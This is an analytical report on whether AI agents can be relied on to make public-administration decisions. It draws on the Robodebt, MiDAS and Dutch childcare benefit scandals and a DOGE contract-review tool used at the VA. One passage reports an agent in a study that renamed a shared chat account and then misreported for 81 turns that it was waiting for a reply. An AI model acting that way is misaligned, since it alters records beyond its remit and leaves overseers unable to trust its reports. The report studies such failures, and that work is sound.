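# Dependability of AI Agents in Public Administration

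## What public administration requires of an AI agent

Public administration is the part of government that applies general laws to particular people and firms. Officials grant pensions, assess taxes, license taxi drivers and reclaim benefits they have overpaid. Each act of this kind that settles somebody's rights or duties is an administrative decision, and a national tax or benefits agency makes millions of them a year. Ordinary software has handled the simplest for decades. It could not read a landlord's letter, notice that a payslip was missing, ask for it and explain the outcome in plain words. Governments are now starting to give that work to AI agents. In September 2026 a working group of officials described the change in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*: AI in government is moving from tools that support decisions to systems that act. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy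 democracies that compares its members' policies.)

Whether a public body can safely hand over such decisions to an agent depends on what the agent does, what the law requires and what evidence the body has. Human caseworkers also lose documents, misread rules and treat similar cases differently, so the fair comparison is with the service as it runs today.

An AI agent here means a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, with little direction at each step, using tools to do things such as read files, send messages or change records. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition, but it includes systems built on other technology and reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over long periods. An agent told to complete a rent allowance claim might open the file, query the tax register, write to the landlord and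 draft the decision. A chatbot that only answers a question about rent allowances is not an agent in this sense.

### One claim, from application to audit

Suppose a woman who works irregular shifts applies for a means-tested housing benefit by filling in a form and attaching a lease and three payslips. An agent could help her with the form, or spot that page two of the lease is missing while she is still online. Some agencies have nearly eliminated the application stage. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the Dutch child benefit scheme, in which the municipality registers a birth and passes the data on, and the benefits agency prepares an application that the parents only have to check. In 2014, a conventional computer system then decided 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because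 the case crossed borders and the database lacked the facts. Agents might make it possible to automate these remaining cases, which include the awkward ones.

The next step is to gather the facts that the legal rule requires, such as who lives in a flat or how much someone earned in which months. An agent could query registers, read the payslips and write to the employer. The danger is that a fact is missing, nobody notices, and the agent fills the gap with a plausible guess.

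Then someone has to apply the rule to the facts. Ordinary software is better than a language model at checking an income against a threshold. An agent might help with questions that require judgment, such as whether a cousin who has slept on the sofa since March belongs to the household.

A decision on a claim grants it, refuses it or sets an amount, and then binds both the state and the claimant. An agent with access to the payment system could enter the decision there directly. Errors can then spread to other agencies. For example, the Dutch tax authority's figure for a citizen's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it for their own means-tested schemes.

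The claimant then receives a notice with reasons. Language models write such letters fluently, which is useful but also risky, because a well-written letter can give reasons that had little to do with the outcome. If she appeals, an official who did not make the decision reviews it, and a court may review it after that. An agent could assemble the file for that official and mark the contradictions in it. Months later, an auditor samples finished cases to see how the office is doing. An agent could reread every file, provided the office recorded what was looked up and when.

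At any of these stages, the agent may have one of three roles. It assists when a caseworker uses its output, such as a summary of the file, to reach her own conclusion. It recommends when it proposes an outcome that she accepts or rejects. It decides when its output takes effect without a person approving it first. How good the agent has to be depends on its role. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that if nobody can predict which tasks an agent will get wrong, a 90% success rate may be good enough for assisting a person but not for working alone. When the agent only assists, the person using its output can catch the failures.

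That argument assumes that the human catches the errors. An assistant that leaves a doctor's letter out of its summary of a disability claim has nearly decided the claim, even if its role is only to assist. Older evidence also suggests that keeping a caseworker in the process does not by itself make it safer. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, cite a study of rule-based advice systems in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where the system covered the whole case. Most errors arose where it covered only part of the case, because civil servants relied on it too much.

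### Where the discretion goes

Discretion is the choice an official has when the rules do not fix one answer. Street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers and welfare workers who deal with citizens directly. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), the classic account of discretion, argues that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

Lipsky doubted that more detailed rules would remove discretion. Welfare regulations were already encyclopedic, and they were so contradictory and changeable that staff could enforce them only selectively, which left staff to choose which ones to enforce. Many situations are also too complicated for a programmed format, and people want officials to be both impartial and compassionate about special circumstances, two demands that conflict. But Lipsky also saw that overloaded offices process people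 in batches, and that at worst their staff fall into favouritism and stereotyping.

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, traced how computers reduced this discretion. Officials who awarded student grants in the Netherlands once had enormous leeway. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. From the mid-1960s, computers took over the printing and then the standard assessments. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new statute in 1986, the computer made the decisions, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

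The sewing rule disappeared, which was no loss, but so did the power to make sensible exceptions. Before the Netherlands automated speeding fines in 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get the fine reduced. After that, neither the law nor the agency allowed such reductions.

Discretion had moved to the systems' designers, because someone still has to decide what a vague term means in code. The designers of the student-finance software chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis therefore wanted parliaments to review such translations of law into software and agencies to publish their decision trees.

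Using an agent moves discretion again, this time to the agent itself. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent compiling evidence makes small discretionary choices about which information to include and how to present it. No caseworker made those choices and no designer wrote them down. This weakens the 2002 remedy, because the agency can publish the instructions it gave the agent but has no decision tree to publish. To learn how the model weighs a fact such as a cousin staying on the sofa, the agency has to test it on many such cases.

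### Dependability

Engineers have a settled vocabulary for describing whether a system can be relied on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Because the trust must be justified, a system that happens to work is not dependable unless there are grounds for expecting it to work. Four attributes of dependability matter most in public administration.

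- Reliability is continuity of correct service. The housing office gets claims right on Monday and on Friday.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A late letter is a nuisance, while a wrongful demand for years of back payments can cost a family its home.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, including its records.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo changes and repairs, for instance when parliament amends the rule in July.

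*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how an agent can breach integrity without malice. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information over the office chat. It renamed the account it was logged in with "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account name, and resetting the agent would not have restored it, because the change was in a shared system outside the agent. A similar change in a population register would be serious. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly adds recoverability and governability to the qualities that evaluators should test in systems that take actions.

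The same vocabulary distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. An outdated rent table is a fault, the wrong figure it puts in the claimant's file is an error, and the wrong decision she receives is a failure. There is time to catch the error before it leads to the failure. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that was wrong. That covers the travel-expenses software, which may have run exactly as its designers intended.

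Public law makes demands that engineering attributes do not fully cover. In the continental tradition that Bovens and Zouridis describe, an administrative act must have a basis in law, the law must set a standard for the act's content, and the administration must apply that law. Officials must prepare decisions carefully, justify them and treat like cases alike. Citizens can object within the agency and then go to court. A system might run for years without a fault and still refuse people on grounds that no statute contains, or in terms too vague to dispute. Countries differ in how far the law lets a machine decide alone. For a public body, then, dependability means justified confidence that a system will do its task correctly, lawfully and consistently, and that people will be able to notice and correct its failures.

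### What a success rate hides

If the housing claim takes an agent twenty steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one claim in five therefore has an error in at least one step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges this formula to calculate how long a task an agent can finish. With step accuracy p, an agent completes tasks of ln s / ln p steps at success rate s. A small gain in accuracy therefore makes much longer tasks possible. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 690.

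Real runs depart from this model, since accuracy drifts over a long task and agents sometimes correct themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent error as only a useful starting assumption. It describes a more uneven pattern, in which some runs go well and others go badly off course. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the study sampled only failures, it gives no failure rate, and the tasks were not benefit claims. Still, it suggests that when an agent decides a claim wrongly, the file may often already contain evidence against the decision,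 such as a payslip.

If step accuracy rises to 99.9%, all twenty steps succeed 98% of the time. Over a million decisions, that still leaves 20,000 wrong. Whether this is tolerable depends on how many decisions the office gets wrong now, how much harm the errors do, and who is harmed, which an average does not show.

Pass^k measures part of what public administration requires. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, under written policies and with access to the company's records. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. (To estimate it, one runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and computes C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible sets of k runs that contain no failure.) Programmers often care instead about the chance that at least one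 attempt works, because they can test the attempts and keep the good one, but a benefits claimant gets only one decision. For a benefits office, eight attempts might represent eight people with identical circumstances, or one person whom the office reassesses eight times.

Take three agents, each with 90% success per attempt.

| How the 90% arises | All eight right, average over cases | All eight right, worst-served cases |
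|---|---|---|
| Every case succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | 43% |
| Half the cases always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 58% | 17% |
| Nine cases in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 90% | 0% |

The agent in the bottom row is wrong about the same tenth of claimants every time, yet it has the best pass^8 and looks the most consistent. For a given average success rate, pass^k rises as errors concentrate on particular cases, so an agent can score well while failing everyone whose payslips come from two employers. The errors of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that later ones have long overtaken, were concentrated in this way. It succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Yao and colleagues measured roughly 25%, because the model nearly always got some tasks right and nearly always got others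 wrong.

An office therefore needs success rates for each kind of case and claimant as well as an overall rate, and it should not assume that better models will solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task in two test suites. Accuracy had improved much faster than reliability over two years, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Many were also sensitive to how a request was worded, which is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike. On the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. Tests closer to casework are scarce, and Rystrøm and colleagues found no benchmark that met all their criteria for public-sector use.

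### Why copies of one model err together

The five hundred caseworkers in a benefits office have different habits. One is harsh about late forms, and another never checks the second page. Because they make different mistakes, a claimant who appeals has a fair chance of reaching someone who won't repeat the first official's error. Copies of one AI model share the same learned parameters, so when given the same file, they compute nearly the same probabilities for what to write next. Their outputs differ only because of random sampling and small hardware effects. If one copy misreads a certain kind of payslip, the rest are likely to misread it too. Adjusting the settings does not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that one model's outputs stay alike even when users change the prompt or increase the randomness.

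Getting a second opinion from another copy of the same agent is no safeguard if the copies make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority decision is right 97% of the time. Three copies that always err together are right 90% of the time, the same as one copy.

Checking one model's answers with a model from a different company helps less than one would hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77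 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, against the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is the closest of these studies to administration. For 98.4% of its legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The overlap may be smaller in open-ended casework, where models don't all see the same tempting wrong answers, but an agency would need to measure it before relying on that.

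When models share errors, they can reject the same people everywhere, as a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows. Each of twenty firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, around 20% got none. Job-seekers can still apply to other firms, but Lipsky observed that people who depend on public services can rarely choose who provides them. A claimant may face the same model at the housing office, at the tax office and on appeal.

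When every copy of an agent makes the same misreading, the error is easier to find and correct than the separate mistakes of five hundred caseworkers, which have to be corrected one person at a time. An auditor can detect the shared error from a modest sample, and an engineer can fix it in every copy at once. The people it has already harmed still need new decisions, and the office can find them only if it recorded which files the agent read and what information it took from each.

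## Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Three automated systems harmed large numbers of people before any government gave such work to language models. Australia's Robodebt demanded that people on welfare repay money they did not owe. Michigan's MiDAS accused unemployed workers of fraud. The Dutch tax authority drove parents into debt by reclaiming their childcare benefit. All three are now standard warnings about algorithms in government, but the software did different work in each. It calculated the debts in Australia and issued the accusations in Michigan, but in the Netherlands it only selected which files an official would review.

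### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on what they earned that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year. When the two figures differed, the Department of Human Services used to pass the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year, to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply details. In 2015 the department set out to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past years, mostly without officers.

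According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, the new procedure had the software prompt the claimant to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not answer, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. It then treated the average as her income in every fortnight.

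For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and spend the second half on benefit, truthfully reporting no income. To keep the sums simple, her benefit in this example is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
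| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435, although she had received exactly what she was legally entitled to. Averaging also understates her income in the months she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so the two errors do not cancel out. The method is accurate only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the Commission, pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many claimants do not work standard full-time hours, and that a student's academic year does not match the tax year.

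AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told officers to send callers back to the website. But in a manual version it had run in 2015, staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax figures when a claimant did not reply, so the rule could produce false debts even when people applied it.

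Many claimants never had a real chance to answer. The letters went to addresses that were sometimes years old, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department had told claimants on its website to keep payslips for six months, but then asked about earnings from as long as five years before. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

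In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the statute. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. Weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments prepared that proposal. It also found that in 2017 a Social Services official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

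The errors became public within months of the full launch in September 2016, when the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. Newspapers reported many cases of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. The department asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion only when two claimants went to the Federal Court. His advice of September 2019 led to the end of the scheme two months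 later.

In June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts, and in November that year it settled a class action for a further A$112 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation. Claimants may take a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750 or have their losses assessed, and the last payments should arrive by July 2028. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

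### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which Bridge Michigan (2024) described as a $52 million computer, began handling the state's new unemployment claims in October 2013. The state agency averaged wages as Australia did, but over a shorter period. Workers claimed benefits weekly, while employers reported wages quarterly. Suppose a man earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and drew $300 a week in benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, his wages come to $600 a week, so he appears to have worked the whole quarter and hidden it. The apparent overpayment is $2,100. The Associated Press (2017) reported that state law set fraud penalties of 400%, which would add $8,400.

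Fraud also requires intent, and a mismatch between two records doesn't show what a person intended. Yet until August 2015 the computer alone resolved most of these cases as fraud. According to a class action described in another Associated Press report, the software sent out questions and then issued a determination. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the results and that penalties were automatic. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Some learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

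The 93% error rate usually cited for MiDAS comes from a first, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state unemployment agency re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The complete review, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017), covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The unemployment agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had started the case and an investigator had then taken part. In total, it reversed about 70% of the findings, or some 44,000.

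A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been owed the money. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the wages belonged to different weeks. The agency also reversed findings based on averaging whenever the employer failed to supply a weekly breakdown. The 70% figure therefore covers accusations that the evidence did not support, whether or not the person was innocent.

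Even with a person involved, 44% of the findings could not be upheld, perhaps because investigators trusted the flag on the file or applied the same averaging rule. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases sent to them may have differed from the start. The agency's ordinary work also contained errors. In the year to September 2016, after it had stopped automatic fraud findings, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of its decisions that came before them. The share across all decisions was presumably lower, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong.

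The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A federal lawsuit ended that February in an agreement that committed the agency to its new practices. The class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) announced a payment of $20 million for people whose property the state had seized without due process, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. By then the earliest victims had waited about a decade. In InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, the claimants' lawyer feared that some victims might have no remedy, after the state disclosed in court that it had also run MiDAS on claims going back another six years.

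### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs through a scheme separate from its general child benefit. About 583,000 households received this money around 2020. The tax authority's benefits department pays in advance and checks later, so it often has to ask for some of the money back.

The authority applied the law in a way that made these repayments ruinous. A parent who could not document her full share of the childcare costs lost the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 owed the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Officials could also label a debtor as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could bar her from a personal repayment plan. In some periods the authority, like MiDAS, inferred bad faith from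 a number, because any debt above a certain amount triggered the label directly.

The department also used a separate risk-scoring model, and from April 2013 to November 2019 it ran new applications and changes through the model every month. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, compared each new one with them on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance from home to the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) in July 2020, explains the procedure. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand and always made the decision themselves, but they could not see why the model had given an application a high score.

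The model selected about 26,000 applications for childcare benefit and 67,000 for rent benefit, from some 80,000 people. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of these cases, and about 5,500 of the 80,000 people are recognised victims of the scandal. The benefits department's study of how these cases were handled, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that officials had checked because the benefit was large, matching the two groups by outcome. Excluding files that were included because the parent was a known victim, 146 of 500 people in the model's group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

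The department was examining its own conduct, although two outside professors validated the method. It did not judge whether any individual decision was right. But the comparison suggests that parents had similar outcomes however their file had reached an official. The law and the way staff applied it caused most of the harm, and the model influenced which parents were exposed to that harm.

That exposure was discriminatory. The model used only whether an applicant was Dutch, and being foreign raised the score. Nationality is relevant to these claims because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully, but the model did not check residence status. The data protection authority's records show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority says it dates from 2013. The department dropped it when retraining showed that it no longer improved predictions.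 Separately from the model, staff investigating organised fraud pulled lists of applicants by nationality, and in two investigations they included everyone of a particular nationality. The data protection authority found both practices unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, although the model did not use them.

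A childminding agency in Eindhoven and a daycare centre in Almere had raised the alarm. DutchNews (2019) reported that half the parents at the daycare centre had lost the benefit, and that nearly all of those had foreign backgrounds. When the regulator first asked in 2017, the tax authority replied that it held no data on dual nationality and did not select by nationality. It corrected this two years later. A parliamentary committee then concluded that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021. In 2024 a further parliamentary inquiry found that the model had no statistically relevant indicators and no correction for bias, and that officials had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. Compensation began in 2020, and in December 2020 the government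 promised each recognised victim at least €30,000.

### Wrong policy carried out correctly

Robodebt had software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted earnings twice when an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. But most of the damage came when it worked as designed. Avižienis and colleagues would count this as a failure of the specification, which in public administration means that a wrong policy was carried out correctly. A more capable agent offers no protection against this, because an agent that follows instructions well will also follow unlawful ones.

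Ordinary testing can miss an unlawful rule, because an agency tests a system against its own rules. The Ombudsman did roughly this in 2017 when he examined Robodebt's business rules, was satisfied that they matched the legislation, and reported that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. If the department had tested an AI agent against the same rules, an agent that averaged everybody's income would have got every answer right. Somebody must first check the rules against the statute, and that person must be free to reject them. The Royal Commission recommended that when a proposal goes to Cabinet, ministers also receive any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation.

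This failure can also occur without a scandal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later investigated a different practice, in which the same Australian agency apportioned income between periods under a provision in force from 2003 to 2020. The tribunal also found problems with that practice.

All three governments shifted the burden of proof to claimants, and an agency could also use agents to do this. In Australia, the government treated a person's silence as confirmation of the debt. In the Netherlands, officials were supposed to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. In the sampled childcare files where the parent had not fully answered the first letter, they sent one in 71 of 221 cases from the model's group and in 14 of 197 from the other group. The agency decides whether silence counts as an admission, however skilled the agent is. Cheap agents may make it more tempting to decide that it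 does. If pursuing a discrepancy costs almost nothing, an office can pursue smaller and older ones, while finding a five-year-old payslip takes the claimant as much effort as ever.

Warnings reached all three administrations from their own lawyers, tribunals, ombudsmen and, in Almere, a daycare centre. An agent could sort such warnings faster, but the Australian department had read the tribunal's rulings and chosen to treat each as a single case. An agency that corrects decisions only for people who complain can keep applying an unlawful rule for years. A low number of complaints is also poor evidence that decisions are sound, because few people appeal. The 93,000 Dutch applications that the model selected led to 3,700 formal objections, about 4%. Yet in the sample of childcare files from the model, officials granted 46 of the 67 objections and requests for revision.

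The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that people have a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and business rules that outside experts can examine. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that reforms of this kind better protect individual rights but do little about the structural reasons why such schemes arise.

Some of the errors came from rigid rules. Fixed software that receives an annual total without dates can only spread it evenly over the year or stop. It cannot use a sentence such as "I was laid off at Christmas" unless a programmer has foreseen it. A language model could use that sentence, and could also recognise two spellings of one employer's name.

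Discrimination would probably take a different form with AI agents. The Dutch regulator obtained the model's scorecards and found nationality listed on them. An agent that reads whole files has no scorecard, so a surname or birthplace could influence it without being listed as a factor. An agency would have to test for this by giving the agent pairs of files that differ only in those details.

### Could an agent have caught the errors?

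The best evidence that agents might have prevented some of this harm comes from Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) broke down the first 6,872 reversals among cases that had involved staff. In 15% of them, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, evidence had arrived after the decision and nobody had considered it. An agent could have written to the claimant and reread the file when a document came in. These two categories account for about 1,500 wrongful accusations in this group alone.

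The remaining reversals are less encouraging. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged wages. An agent might have noticed that a quarterly total cannot show which weeks someone worked, but it would still have needed the weekly figures, and the agency reported that employers were often slow to supply them. It would also have needed permission to leave the case open, or to close it without a finding, if the figures never came. If its instructions defined averaged wages as sufficient proof, it would not have had that permission or any reason to ask.

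The Australian agent would have needed all this and a way of reaching people, because a claimant who had moved house could not explain anything to an agent that wrote to her old address. Once many people had explained that they had worked for only part of the year, the agent would also have needed a way to tell somebody with the power to stop the letters that the rule itself was wrong. Compliance officers had been reading such explanations for years, but the department removed most of them from the process because the projected savings depended on it.

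This is also the strongest argument for agents. If careful reading had been cheap in 2015, the department could have reviewed all 866,857 discrepancies the way it used to review 20,000 a year. It would probably have found far fewer debts, and the government would have had to give up much of the A$1.1 billion it expected to collect.

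## A language model reviews contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review all their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts by its own count. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit then run by Elon Musk, assigned the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had never worked in government or health care. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of a review tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The tool used a language model to pick out contracts the department could cancel, which Lavingia labelled "munchable".

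ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the contracts the tool had flagged, interviewed Lavingia, and published its findings in June 2025. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints ProPublica's analysis and the wording of the prompt. The tool was a script, not an agent, because it sent the model two requests per contract and the model could not look anything up.

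### Two passes over the first few pages

The script cut every contract to its first 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 words. The opening pages contain only sparse summary information, so the text the model received often didn't describe what the contractor did. According to a comment in the code, the cut kept the text within the model's input limit. OpenAI already had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had under contract. Even with that model, the script could have sent each contract in consecutive pieces, though this would have required more requests.

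In the first pass, the model looked for ten items, such as the supplier, the total value and a short description, and wrote "Not found" for any it could not find. In the second, it received the same 10,000 characters with a list of criteria. Contracts were safe if they provided direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, or "necessary consultants" whose work the department could not bring in-house. They were munchable if they were "multiple layers removed from veterans care", if the department's own employees could easily take over the service, or if they concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

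Lavingia left most of these terms undefined. It is unclear how many layers separate a veteran from the firm that provides a hospital's internet connection. The model also had no list of the contracts that federal law requires and no information about staffing. Some instructions conflicted. One protected health-care IT that directly supported patient care, while another classed "healthcare technology management" as munchable. The model had to consider whether the prices of maintenance contracts seemed reasonable, without other prices for comparison. It also had to distinguish clinical from psychosocial support, but the instructions did not indicate which to keep.

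The prompt also contained three "clarifications based on past analysis errors", and all three made more contracts munchable. Lavingia thought they probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague had found an earlier version not aggressive enough. The developers had corrected the tool for sparing contracts they wanted to cut, but the prompt contained no correction for flagging a contract that a hospital needed. Such corrections make a tool flag more contracts without making it better at distinguishing those that can be cut from those that are needed.

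### The labels

The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable" and generated a short reason for each. Nearly every reason mentioned direct patient care in some form, and a third included the claim that the VA could do the work itself. ProPublica's findings don't include an overall error rate for these labels, so its examples show what kinds of mistakes the model made but not how common they were.

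ProPublica found that the model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These invented values total more than $37 billion. Some values were wrong because a contract mentioned several sums or because the script had an outdated version of it. Neither explanation fully accounts for the same figure appearing about 1,100 times, since unrelated misreadings would have produced different figures. A passage shared by many of the contracts, or a fault in the script, seems more likely. Sorting the list by value would have revealed the repetition.

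In one case the model wrote "Not found" for every item and still labelled the contract munchable. It reasoned that it was "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", and assumed that the work was administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text called them critical safety devices. Missing information counted against the contract, much as silence had counted against claimants under Robodebt. The prompt offered no label for a contract that the model could not assess. (Models also decide benefit claims without enough facts, as tests on unemployment cases show.)

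The model flagged several contracts for office internet service as too far removed from patients. It flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", although the prompt exempted a long list of audits by name. It also marked a core part of the VA's own purchasing system as munchable. It flagged very few contracts for DEI, perhaps because the first pages of a contract rarely mention it. Cutting contracts to their first pages could therefore hide reasons to cancel them as well as reasons to keep them.

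### What happened to the list

Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top. He said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and that staff later corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He blamed the mistakes partly on a lack of time and proper tools, and said that nobody could have reviewed 90,000 contracts by hand before the deadline, though his count was higher than the department's. At an hour per contract, the review would have taken about 540 people working full-time for a month. The VA has nearly 500,000 employees, though few know procurement, so a manual review would have been hard but perhaps possible.

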